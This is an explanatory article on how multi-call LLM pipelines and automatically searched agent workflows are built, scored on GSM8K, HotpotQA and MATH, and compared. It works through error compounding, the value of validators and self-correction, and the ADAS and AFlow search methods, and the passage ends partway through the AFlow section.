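# Hand-built LLM pipelines and automatically searched agent workflows: how they are structured and what benchmark comparisons show

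## Model calls, pipelines and the three benchmarks

A large language model is a program that continues text, so it can answer a question by producing the answer one fragment at a time. Many systems built on such models split the work on each question over several requests, each with its own job, such as planning, finding evidence, answering or checking, and pass the results along. Such a program is called a pipeline or workflow. Engineers write most pipelines by hand, but since 2024 researchers have also used programs to search for them automatically. Much of the evidence on whether either kind beats a single well-phrased request comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. The three that recur throughout the comparisons are GSM8K (school arithmetic), HotpotQA (questions about Wikipedia articles) and MATH (competition mathematics).

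### One question, one call or four

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the benchmark of that name, includes a sample question about a member of the rock band Mother Love Bone who died just before its album "Apple" was due out. The task is to name the band he had belonged to earlier. The Wikipedia paragraph on Mother Love Bone names the singer who died, Andrew Wood, but not his earlier band. A paragraph about another album, "Return to Olympus", connects Wood to the band Malfunkshun. Answering the question therefore takes two steps, which researchers call hops.

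The simplest approach is to put the question and the paragraphs in one request to a language model and use the output as the answer. Each such request is a model call, which may return one or more completions (pieces of generated text).

A pipeline might make four calls. The first receives only the question and an instruction to split it, and returns two smaller questions, "Who died?" and "What band was that person in before?" The second receives the paragraphs and the first small question, and returns "Andrew Wood". Program code inserts that name into the second small question, and a third call returns "Malfunkshun". A fourth call receives everything so far and confirms or corrects the answer. All four calls can use the same model with different input text.

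This might help because language models sometimes get both hops right when asked separately but still get the combined question wrong. The share of such cases is called the "compositionality gap". Press and colleagues reported it for GPT-3 in 2022, and *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found it again in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2. But those tests asked for the final output with no written steps in between. A single call can also include the middle step by first writing "the singer was Andrew Wood". The gap is therefore a good argument for intermediate steps but a much weaker one for separate calls.

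### Tokens, prompts and temperature

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. Training teaches a model to predict the next token from the ones before it, as explained in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of reasoning methods (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026). The prompt is all the text a call receives, including the question, any documents, the instructions and sometimes a few worked examples. A role prompt is an instruction that gives one call a job, such as "evidence finder" or "reviewer".

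Temperature controls how random the output is. At each step the model gives every possible next token *i* a score $z_i$, and the temperature $\tau$ determines how those scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token. At zero, the program always takes that token, which is called greedy decoding. At 0.7 or 1, the same prompt sent twice can produce two different answers.

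### Direct prompting, chain of thought and self-consistency

Pipelines have to beat something, and the usual opponents are three simple ways of prompting.

Direct prompting, labelled IO ("input-output") in score tables, calls the model once, with no instruction to reason step by step. Chain of thought (CoT) asks for the reasoning before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Prompted for the answer alone, the model gave 27. When the example in its prompt spelled out the reasoning, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer. The paper's prompts for arithmetic problems generally contained eight such worked examples. A plain instruction to think step by step now often has the same effect.

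Two of their control experiments are relevant to pipelines, where every added call means more tokens. In one, the model had to write a row of dots as long as the equation it needed before giving its answer. In the other, it gave its reasoning only after the answer. Both did about as well as prompting without any reasoning, so extra tokens alone did not help, at least for the 2022 models they tried.

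Self-consistency (CoT-SC) samples several chains of thought at a temperature above zero, throws the reasoning away and keeps the most common final answer. If the samples end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the output is

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the term inside the sum is 1 when sample *i* gave answer *a* and 0 otherwise. In other words, it is a vote. The bet is that correct chains tend to agree while wrong ones go wrong in different places. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), who proposed the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tried it on GSM8K with Google's PaLM-540B model. Greedy chain of thought solved 56.5% of the problems and a vote over 40 samples solved 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to its chain, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%, so simple counting was enough.

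Self-consistency needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits numerical answers far better than essays. The number of calls is a poor measure of cost, because a single call may return all 40 completions and the tokens in each one are still billed. The samples are generated independently and have no roles, so if self-consistency matches a pipeline that spends a similar amount on planners and reviewers, it is hard to argue that those roles helped.

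### What a workflow is, formally

The definition that much of the later work borrows comes from Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, which presents a system that searches for workflows. A workflow *W* consists of nodes joined by edges. Each node is one model call with four settings:

$$N_i = (M_i, P_i, \tau_i, F_i)$$

Here *M* is the model, *P* the prompt, *τ* the temperature and *F* the output format, such as JSON or free text. The edges *E* set the order of the calls and what passes between them. The workflow's topology is the pattern of which calls use the output of which others.

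A designer can write the edges as a graph, with arrows from call to call, or as code. Arrows work well for "three drafts go to one judge" but are clumsy for "run the tests, and if they fail, try again, at most three times", which takes a few lines of Python. Zhang and colleagues chose code for that reason.

Given a task *T* and a scoring function *G*, the best workflow is the one with the highest score:

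$$W^* = \arg\max_{W} G(W, T)$$

"Best" here means best according to *G*. Anything odd about the scoring function becomes something that a search can exploit.

The workflow that AFlow found for HotpotQA has five model calls. Three answer the question independently, and a fourth reads their answers and picks one. The fifth receives the question and the chosen answer, with an instruction to cut the answer down to the bare name or phrase. The workflow has no planner and doesn't split the question into hops, although the benchmark consists mostly of two-hop questions.

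In a workflow like this one, the program fixes the order of the calls before any question arrives. An autonomous agent has a goal and some tools, and after each result the model chooses what to do next, such as searching again or stopping. The distinction is a little fuzzy because workflows can branch. The one that AFlow found for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, runs tests on its code and makes a repair call only if they fail, but both branches were in the program from the start. In *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), "workflow" instead means a plan that a model writes for a task, which the benchmark then grades.

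The term "multi-agent" causes more confusion because papers often describe components such as a planner, an evidence finder and a reviewer as a team. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) points out that in most of these systems, every member of the team is the same base model with a different role prompt, tools and place in the sequence. The paper calls such workflows homogeneous. Zhang and colleagues also treat several published multi-agent systems as functionally equivalent to workflows, since their calls have no autonomy and run in a predetermined order.

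*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* also contains a short proof that a single conversation can replace such a team by switching to the next role prompt at each step. The proof assumes that the tools are deterministic, that the choice of the next role depends only on the visible text and tool results, that both set-ups use the same randomness, and that every role reads the whole history. Under these assumptions, the single conversation produces the same distribution of transcripts as the separate agents, because the same model receives the same text at every step. The proof does not cover the many pipelines that deliberately withhold part of the history from a role, for instance by showing a checker the answer without the reasoning.

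### From written chains to searched structures

In a hand-built pipeline, a person decides which calls to make, in what order, and how to word each prompt. With a system such as DSPy, a person sets up the structure and a program then tunes the prompts inside it. In a searched workflow, the program chooses the structure as well. It might add a reviewer or drop a planner, score each candidate on a set of validation questions, and keep the best one for a final score on separate test questions. One model, the optimizer, writes the candidate workflows, and another, the executor, runs inside them and answers the questions.

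Even when the search is automated, people supply a good deal. AFlow starts from a template and a list of operators, which are ready-made groups of calls such as "ensemble" or "review and revise". It keeps the model, temperature and output format fixed and varies the prompts and the code. Because wording and structure change together, a searched workflow may beat a hand-built one only because its prompts are better worded.

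Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) introduced prompt chaining in *AI Chains*. In their example, three calls turn blunt feedback on a talk into friendly advice. The first extracts the problems, the second suggests remedies for each, and the third writes the paragraph. In their study of 20 people, participants got better results with a chain about 82% of the time, though they could edit the text between steps, which doesn't happen in an automatic pipeline. Chain of thought and self-consistency followed in early 2022. Self-Refine, a hand-built loop in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, appeared in 2023, as did DSPy. In 2024, GPTSwarm treated workflows as graphs and adjusted them by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. ADAS had a model write entire workflows as code, and AFlow then applied tree search to such code.

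### GSM8K and MATH

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 math word problems that OpenAI introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and 7,500 of them are for training and the rest for testing. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many each person gets. Four times 24 is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. Hired contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them again, and the team repaired or discarded any on which the answers disagreed. This check missed at least one error, in a sample problem in the paper about leftover cans of soda, where the reference answer is 11 but the arithmetic gives 14.

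Scoring depends only on the final number. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, uses exact match, so each answer is either right or wrong. A solution with bad reasoning still gets full marks if its final number is right. Such solutions seem to be rare. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct GSM8K solutions from one model and found sound reasoning in all but two.

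MATH, a harder benchmark, was introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). It has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the model must find how many different pairs he can choose. Two yellows make one pair and two different colours make six, so the answer is 7. The model must put its final answer in a marked box, and a program checks it against the reference answer, ignoring harmless differences such as 0.5 versus 1/2. On a sample of 20 problems, with an hour and no calculator, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

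Some scores reported under a benchmark's name cover only part of that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues use all of GSM8K, but their "MATH" set has 617 problems, all from the hardest level and from only four of the seven subjects. They use a fifth of each set for validation and test on the rest.

### HotpotQA and the F1 score

HotpotQA has 112,779 questions. Yang and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the opening paragraphs of two related Wikipedia articles and asked them to write a question that needs both. Many of the questions are like the Mother Love Bone one, where the first hop finds a "bridge" and the second starts from it. Others compare two things, such as whether two bands had the same number of members. In a hand-checked sample of 100 questions, 42 were bridge questions and 27 were comparisons. A pipeline that takes one hop at a time fits bridge questions well, but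 for a comparison it could just as easily look up both facts at once.

HotpotQA comes in two versions. In the "distractor" version, the model receives ten paragraphs, two with the needed facts and eight that only look relevant. In the "full wiki" version, it must find the right paragraphs among the openings of all Wikipedia articles, which is much harder. *F1 is Not Enough!* (2020) notes that the answers to the official test questions are not public, and researchers often use the 7,405 development questions or a sample of them. *KGCaRe* (2026), a question-answering system, used 500. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from HotpotQA for AFlow.

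Answers here are names and phrases, so the usual score gives partial credit. It goes back to *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading-comprehension benchmark. The scoring program strips punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", then treats the prediction and the reference (the "gold" answer) as unordered bags of tokens, here simply words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

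$$F1 = \frac{2\,|\text{pred} \cap \text{gold}|}{|\text{pred}| + |\text{gold}|}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all questions.

If the gold answer is "Malfunkshun", which is one token, the output "Malfunkshun" scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1. The output "Andrew Wood's former band was Malfunkshun" is just as correct, but it has six tokens and shares one with the gold answer, so it scores 2 × 1 / (6 + 1), or about 0.29. If the gold answer is "King Edward II", the output "King Edward III" names the wrong king but scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or about 0.67.

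People averaged an F1 of 91.4 out of 100 when Yang and colleagues compared one crowd worker's answers with those of others.

The last call of AFlow's HotpotQA workflow trims the answer to a bare name, and Zhang and colleagues say that formatting affects scores on such questions. If a workflow's F1 rises, it may be finding Malfunkshun more often, or it may have been finding it all along and now leaves out the extra words. Exact match doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it gives the wordy answer zero.

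## How a hand-built pipeline is put together, stage by stage

A hand-built pipeline usually divides five jobs among its calls: planning, extracting evidence, generating candidate answers, validating them, and trimming the final answer. The call at the end of AFlow's HotpotQA workflow does the last of these jobs. Few pipelines have a separate call for every job, and one call often does two or three. Most of the jobs go back to prompting methods published in 2022 and 2023.

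### Planning

A planning call usually receives only the question and returns a list of steps or smaller questions, such as the two hops of the Mother Love Bone question.

Least-to-most prompting, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2022, made planning a separate stage. One call breaks a problem into simpler ones. Further calls solve these in order, and the program adds each answer to the next prompt. In self-ask, which Press and colleagues proposed the same year, the model writes and answers one follow-up question at a time instead of planning every step first, so each question can use the earlier answers. A program can also stop the model after each question and get the answer from a search engine. Plan-and-Solve, from 2023, prompts the model to devise a plan and then carry it out in a single completion.

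The plan itself may be bad. If the planner's question is who founded Mother Love Bone instead of who died, the later calls may correctly answer the wrong question. *Textualized Agent-Style Reasoning for Complex Tasks by Multiple Round LLM Generation* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) says that several later methods dropped the planning stage because of this risk. In the paper's own system, AgentCOT, the model chooses one action at a time and writes down its evidence and an intermediate result before moving on. On most of the six datasets tested, this beat a version in which the model wrote the same kinds of material in a single completion. The single-completion version did better on GSM8K with GPT-3.5, and Liang and colleagues suspect that explicit decomposition can disrupt arithmetic reasoning.

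The size of the steps also matters. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose plan is a list of conditions to make true, such as "the athlete's average pace is computed". In a text-based science simulator, vague conditions made the checking call less reliable, while very fine ones added calls without improving accuracy. Conditions that described one observable change worked best.

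### Extracting evidence

An evidence call receives the question, or one part of it, along with some documents. It returns the facts or sentences that are relevant to the answer.

Demonstrate-Search-Predict, which Khattab and colleagues at Stanford introduced in late 2022, was an influential early version of this stage. In its "search" stage, the model writes search queries and a retrieval program returns passages. Later queries can use names from earlier passages, as bridge questions require. In the "predict" stage, the model answers from the passages, and the "demonstrate" stage supplies worked examples for the prompts. DSPy grew out of this system.

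The worst failure here is omitting needed evidence. If the call keeps the paragraph on Mother Love Bone but drops the one on "Return to Olympus", and later calls receive only the extract, their input won't mention Malfunkshun. The retrieval program may also miss the paragraph. Jeong and colleagues traced about 76% of their system's failures on MuSiQue, a benchmark with questions of up to four hops, to missing evidence. Their validator kept rejecting unsupported findings, but the system had no better paragraph to try.

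When the same system had to report complete results on web research tasks that involved several entities, the model also tended to fill gaps with plausible values that had no source. The system did better when it passed on partial findings and marked them as uncertain.

### Generating candidate answers

A candidate call receives the question and the output of any earlier stages, and returns an answer, usually with reasoning. Many pipelines generate several candidates. Self-consistency does this by sampling the same prompt repeatedly, while two families of methods from 2023 also vary the prompt.

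In multi-persona debate, the program prompts a model to answer the question in several roles, with a separate call for each. Each call's answer is then shown to the other roles, which may revise their own. After a few rounds, the program takes a vote or uses a judge call to choose an answer. Solo Performance Prompting is a variant that uses fewer calls, because one model writes every persona's lines in a single completion.

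MedPrompt, which Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built for multiple-choice medical exams, finds training questions similar to the current one and adds them to the prompt, along with reasoning the model wrote for them earlier. It then runs the model on the question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer. Shuffling the options guards against a tendency to choose option A regardless of which answer is correct. HotpotQA questions have no options to shuffle, but a pipeline can shuffle the candidate answers it shows to a judge.

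More candidates help only if their mistakes differ. Five calls to the same model with the same incomplete extract will probably all miss Malfunkshun, and a vote among them will make the wrong answer look well supported. Debate can also replace a right answer with a wrong one when the model is shown the other candidates, a risk that independent sampling avoids.

### Validating the answer

A validation call receives the question and a candidate answer, often with the evidence or reasoning behind it, and returns a verdict, a critique or a corrected answer. Self-Refine (Madaan et al.), now a baseline in many score tables, uses one model for all of this. The model critiques and rewrites its answer until it finds nothing more to fix or the program reaches a limit.

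A validator's approval is informative but far from conclusive, because a validator can approve a wrong answer or reject a right one. When Jeong and colleagues compared their validator's final approval with the reference answers, the two agreed 79% of the time on HotpotQA and 60% on MuSiQue.

The same paper estimates that the system's F1 on HotpotQA would fall from 67.2 to 16.2 if its validator approved everything. Jeong and colleagues calculated the lower figure by rescaling scores with a factor taken from the recorded runs. IRCoT, an older method that alternates retrieval and reasoning without a validator, scored 60.7 in the same comparison with GPT-3. The 16.2 therefore probably reflects how heavily this particular loop relies on its validator, and a pipeline with a different design could lose far less.

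### Formatting the answer

A formatting call receives the chosen answer, usually with the question, and returns only the string that the scoring program expects. Plan-and-Solve has an early version of this stage, a short second prompt that extracts the final number from the written solution.

Formatting can cut too much or too little, or produce output that a program can't read. When Jeong and colleagues reran three older methods, including Plan-and-Solve, on a travel-planning benchmark, between 12% and 18% of the outputs were malformed.

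A strict output format can also hurt reasoning when one call has to both reason and format the answer. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, asked models to answer in the style of a function call, the structured text that normally triggers a tool, but gave them no tools. On GSM8K questions with distracting text added, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 78.6% for Qwen3-32B and from 90.7% to 86.8% for GPT-4.1 mini, but only from 85.4% to 84.8% for the small Qwen3-4B. On HotpotQA the small model lost the most, 3.9 points, while the other two lost 0.2 and 1.4. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, which required the small model's answers to match the reference exactly but gave the other two credit if their output contained it.

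These losses are a decent argument for letting one call reason freely and leaving the formatting to another.

### One question through four published roles

A recent HotpotQA pipeline combines most of these jobs. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that tunes a pipeline's prompts and picks a model for each role. The program starts from four hand-written roles, which the paper publishes in full. The Mother Love Bone question might go through these roles as follows.

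The *document analyst* must extract entities, dates, titles and relationships, and not guess the answer unless the evidence is explicit. It could return that Andrew Wood sang in Mother Love Bone, that he died shortly before "Apple" was due out, and that "Return to Olympus" is an album by Malfunkshun, with Wood as singer.

The *evidence validator* must find the facts that support or refute possible answers and identify the strongest chain of evidence. For example, it could report that one paragraph supports Wood as the member who died, another places him in Malfunkshun, and none supports a different band.

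The *reasoning specialist* has to connect the question to the answer in a short path, such as "Mother Love Bone, then Andrew Wood, then Malfunkshun".

The *answer summarizer* receives these three texts and the original input. It must return one short phrase between answer tags, with no explanation. Here it returns "Malfunkshun".

The analyst, validator and specialist calls run in parallel, and none of them receives another's output. The validator therefore can't catch an error in the analyst's notes, and the specialist works from the raw paragraphs. Only the summarizer can notice when the three disagree. The pipeline has no planner. Its design is closer to an ensemble of three differently worded prompts than to the chain its role names suggest, in which the validator would check the analyst's facts before the specialist reasoned from them.

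With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in all four roles and before any tuning, this pipeline answered 61.6% of 500 HotpotQA questions exactly right. Direct prompting of the same model got 52.6%, and adding chain of thought raised that to 61.0% in a single call, three questions short of the pipeline. The pipeline cost about 4.2 times as much as the single chain-of-thought call by Cai and colleagues' accounting, which weights tokens by the price of the model.

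### ZEBRA's direct, research and synthesize stages

In *ZEBRA*, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026) study how to divide a fixed budget among the stages of a pipeline. Their HotpotQA pipeline is a chain. The first stage, *direct*, answers the question immediately. *Research* splits the question into two to four smaller questions and answers each with a specific fact, but gives no final answer. *Synthesize* receives the direct answer and the facts, with an instruction to keep the direct answer unless the facts contradict it. Each stage can revise its own output until its share of the budget runs out or it stops making changes.

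The order is almost the reverse of the four roles, with a candidate answer first and then planning and evidence to test it. Unlike in the four-role pipeline, none of the calls receives the Wikipedia paragraphs, so GPT-4o mini has to supply every fact from what it learned in training. If *direct* wrongly answers "Green River", the earlier band of some other members of Mother Love Bone, *research* might mention Wood and Malfunkshun and correct the error. It might equally repeat the error, because the same model writes both.

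When a run produces several candidate answers, the program keeps the one with the highest F1 against the gold answer. Suppose *direct* returns "Malfunkshun" and *synthesize* wrongly changes it to "Green River". The run gets full marks for the first answer, although a user would have received the second. A deployed system has no gold answer, so it has to return the last candidate, take a vote or use another LLM call to judge the candidates.

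Hamri and Talgam-Cohen disclose this. No call in their pipeline receives the gold answer, and they apply the same rule to every way of dividing the budget, so it doesn't favour any of them by design. They also rescored the runs using the last non-empty candidate, which is roughly what a user would get. This lowered the scores but didn't change the ranking. Average F1 fell from 0.474 to 0.438 with their main method of dividing the budget, and from 0.430 to 0.397 with a simpler method in which a language model proposes the split.

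The original rule can't show whether a later stage is worth having, though. Under it, an extra candidate can raise a run's score but never lower it, so the results don't show the damage that *synthesize* does to good answers.

### How errors compound

In a chain, each call depends on what came before. Let $q_i$ be the probability that stage *i* succeeds when all earlier stages have succeeded. If no later stage can repair a failure, a chain of *k* stages succeeds with probability

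$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_k$$

Suppose a pipeline extracts the right evidence 90% of the time, reasons correctly from good evidence 90% of the time and formats a correct answer properly 97% of the time. Then

$$0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.97 \approx 0.79$$

The chain gets about one question in five wrong, even though each stage looks reliable. A single call with an accuracy of 0.80 would beat it. Perfect formatting would raise the chain's accuracy to only 0.81, while improving extraction from 0.90 to 0.97 would raise it to about 0.85. Adding another stage that makes one in twenty correct answers wrong would lower it to 0.75.

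Real pipelines often do better than this, because later calls can recover from earlier errors. If the reasoning call also receives the original paragraphs and makes up for 40% of the bad extractions, the first factor rises from 0.90 to 0.94 and the whole chain to 0.82. This uses more tokens, since the model has to process the same paragraphs again. In Cai and colleagues' pipeline, three calls each process all the paragraphs.

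### When a checker helps

A validator is supposed to recover lost answers too, but it can also lose good ones. Whether it pays depends on five numbers:

- *p*, the accuracy before checking
- *d*, the detection rate, or the chance that the checker rejects a wrong answer
- *f*, the false-alarm rate, or the chance that it rejects a right answer
- *r*, the repair rate, or the chance that revising a rejected wrong answer makes it right
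- *s*, the chance that a wrongly rejected right answer is still right after revision

A final answer can be right in three ways. It was right and the checker accepted it, which has probability $p(1-f)$. It was right, the checker rejected it and it survived the revision, which has probability $pfs$. Or it was wrong, and the checker caught it and the revision fixed it, which has probability $(1-p)dr$. The new accuracy is the sum:

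$$p' = p(1-f) + pfs + (1-p)dr$$

Subtracting *p* leaves the change that checking makes:

$$p' - p = (1-p)\,dr - p\,f(1-s)$$

The first term is the share of questions that checking repairs and the second is the share that it breaks. Checking therefore helps only when

$$p < \frac{dr}{dr + f(1-s)}$$

Suppose a checker catches 40% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, and revision then fixes 30% of the wrong answers it receives but breaks 30% of the right ones. Overall, checking fixes 12% of wrong answers and breaks 1.5% of right ones. If the pipeline starts at 93% accuracy, then out of 1,000 questions, checking fixes about 8 of the 70 wrong answers and breaks about 14 of the 930 right ones, so accuracy falls to about 92.4%. If the pipeline starts at 50%, the same checker fixes 60 answers and breaks 7 or 8, so accuracy rises to about 55%. Checking raises accuracy only if the pipeline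 starts below about 89%, which is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.015).

So a validator that improves accuracy on a hard benchmark can reduce it on an easy one, even if it checks answers equally well on both. Even with no false alarms, this checker would add less than one point at 93%. An instruction like the one in ZEBRA's *synthesize* stage, to keep the first answer unless something contradicts it, should lower *f*, but it will probably lower *d* as well.

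The rates are fixed in the formula, but in practice they depend on the model and the questions. Researchers have argued for several years about how good the rates are.

### Can a model correct itself?

Most of that argument concerns intrinsic self-correction, where a model reviews and revises its own answer without help from tests, search results, people or other models. Self-Refine popularized this in 2023. Later that year, Huang and colleagues reported that models often fail to improve their reasoning this way. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and note the further criticism that some of the reported gains depended on gold answers. If a gold answer decides which outputs to revise, *d* is 1 and *f* is 0, so accuracy can't fall. ZEBRA's best-candidate rule hides damage in much the same way.

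The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi et al., 2024) found no reliable evidence that prompting alone produces self-correction on general tasks. Self-correction did work with trustworthy outside feedback, and on some tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers split into parts. A later benchmark, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), reported sizeable gains both with and without outside resources, though the gains with outside resources were steadier.

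*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured some of the quantities in the formula on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, using older models. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10%. When a different prompt told the models to check their work and fix any errors, GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its wrong answers and Claude corrected 29%. Claude could not have corrected more errors than it detected if it revised only answers it had first rejected, so a prompt to "check and correct" seems to work partly as a second attempt at the problem.

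Li also reports that DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models, corrected the smallest share of its errors, and suggests that strong models make deeper mistakes that are harder to fix. That's plausible, but DeepSeek corrected 5 of 30 errors, and the confidence interval for that share overlaps those of the other two models. A more basic limitation is that Li tested correction only on wrong answers, so the results don't show how often revision makes right answers wrong. DeepSeek started with 470 right answers out of 500. If the same prompt had made six of those wrong, about 1.3%, DeepSeek would have ended with fewer right answers than it started with.

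Stav and colleagues tested five models on several benchmarks and reported both how many answers went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong, as shares of all questions. These shares are the two terms of the formula for the change in accuracy. Dividing the first by the share of answers that were initially wrong gives *dr*, and dividing the second by the share that were initially right gives *f*(1 − *s*). These two values determine the break-even accuracy for each model and task. The table gives five cases, in percent. SAT is Boolean satisfiability, a kind of logic puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions.

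| Model and task | Right before | Fixed | Broken | Right after | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.0 | 89 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH multiple choice | 39.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 42.8 | 58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 | 37 |

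Only the Mistral and DeepSeek changes are statistically significant, but the break-even points vary widely. A model with low initial accuracy doesn't necessarily gain from revision. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 35% of the BBEH questions right at first, but revision changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed only 20% of its wrong answers. In the word game Codenames, the same model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score dropped.

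Self-correction worked best on SAT, where no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. This is probably because a model can check a proposed solution against the formula clause by clause. Within BBEH, the average gain was also larger on tasks that two language-model judges had rated as easier to verify. Some arithmetic is easy to verify too, but redoing a sum won't reveal a misreading of the question in the first step.

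Stav and colleagues compared each revised answer with a single first answer, so their gains don't show that reviewing works better than using the same number of tokens on, say, more samples and a vote. One set-up that Cai and colleagues tested chains two pairs of calls, and in each pair one call answers and the next looks for errors and missing cases. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and untuned prompts, this chain scored 59.0% on HotpotQA, two points below a single chain of thought. Its average over five benchmarks was also slightly lower, 66.8 against 67.2, and it cost nearly four times as much.

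Two lines of work try to improve the reviewer. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes moving the review to a fresh session, so that the answer no longer looks like the model's own. It cites Tsui's finding that models often miss errors in their own output but correct the same errors when the text is presented as someone else's. Across 14 open models, the average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%. A pipeline can easily run the review in a fresh session, because a separate validation call need not include the earlier conversation. However, Tsui's finding concerns only missed errors, and a reviewer that catches more of them may also raise more false alarms.

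Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, have the model write its solution as a series of short, complete steps. If the answer is judged wrong, the model names the first faulty step, and the program keeps everything before it and resamples the rest. When the gold answer was used to decide which solutions needed correcting, the method fixed 34% more of them than the same procedure with unstructured reasoning. When the model had to judge its own answers, the method matched or beat earlier self-correction methods. Samanta and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty of self-correction to verification. Their models could often repair a solution once it was known to be wrong, but a deployed pipeline has to detect the error itself.

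## How programs search for whole workflows

To search for a workflow, a program needs a set of workflows it could write, a rule for choosing what to try next, and a way to score each attempt. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) call these the search space, the search algorithm and the evaluation function. The evaluation function is usually the average score on the validation questions.

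*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) gives a short loop that many of these systems share. The program keeps an archive *A* of workflows and their scores, and in round *t* it does the following:

$$\hat{A} = \phi(A), \qquad f_t \sim \Pi(\cdot \mid \hat{A}), \qquad s_t = \mathrm{eval}(f_t)$$

The function *φ* selects the part of the archive that goes into the optimizer model's prompt. The optimizer, Π, then writes a new workflow $f_t$, and the program scores it and adds it to the archive. ADAS puts the whole archive into the prompt, while AFlow includes one workflow and the record of edits already tried on it. BayesFlow differs from this loop by judging workflows before they are finished.

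### ADAS

Hu and colleagues call their algorithm Meta Agent Search, but later papers usually call it ADAS, after the paper's title. Hu and colleagues give the optimizer a framework of under 100 lines, with functions for calling a model and formatting prompts, so it only has to write one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer.

The archive can start empty, but in the main experiments it started with five hand-built designs, including chain of thought, self-consistency, Self-Refine and debate. In each round, the optimizer receives the archive, describes a new design in words and then writes the code for it. It reviews its draft twice to check that the design is new. The program then runs the code on the validation questions. If the code crashes, the optimizer can repair it up to five times. The workflow and its score then go into the archive, even if the score is poor.

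Poor workflows stay in the archive because they may contain a useful idea. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds on small puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver has to work out a rule from example grids. GPT-4 was the optimizer and GPT-3.5 the executor, and each candidate attempted 20 validation puzzles five times. In round 3, the optimizer wrote a design that generates several chains of thought, refines the answers and combines the best ones, and many later designs built on it. Varied feedback first appeared in round 5, "expert" critics for specific traits in round 11 and simulated human feedback in round 12. The designs that introduced these ideas didn't score especially well, but the best workflow of the run combined all three. Hu and colleagues compare this to crossover in evolution. This is a plausible account of one run, but it doesn't show that the optimizer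 needed the archive to find that workflow.

Another argument for searching over code is that Python can express any workflow. However, a search with 25 rounds tries only 25 workflows, all of them the kinds that the optimizer tends to write.

The prompt also gets longer with every round because it contains the code of every earlier attempt. Zhang and colleagues, who built AFlow as an alternative, argue that this makes the useful information hard to find. For example, the optimizer might be given two long programs that scored 71 and 74, but it has to infer which of their many differences affected the score.

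### AFlow's search tree

AFlow organises the workflows it tries as a tree. The root is a blank template with one model call and no added prompt. Every other node is a complete workflow that the optimizer made by editing its parent, the workflow directly above it.

Before the search, the program runs the blank template five times on the validation questions, a random 20% of the set, and keeps the questions whose scores vary a lot between runs. This is meant to save money, because a question that every workflow gets right doesn't help to rank them. But the filter also drops questions that the blank template always gets wrong, where a better workflow has the most to gain.

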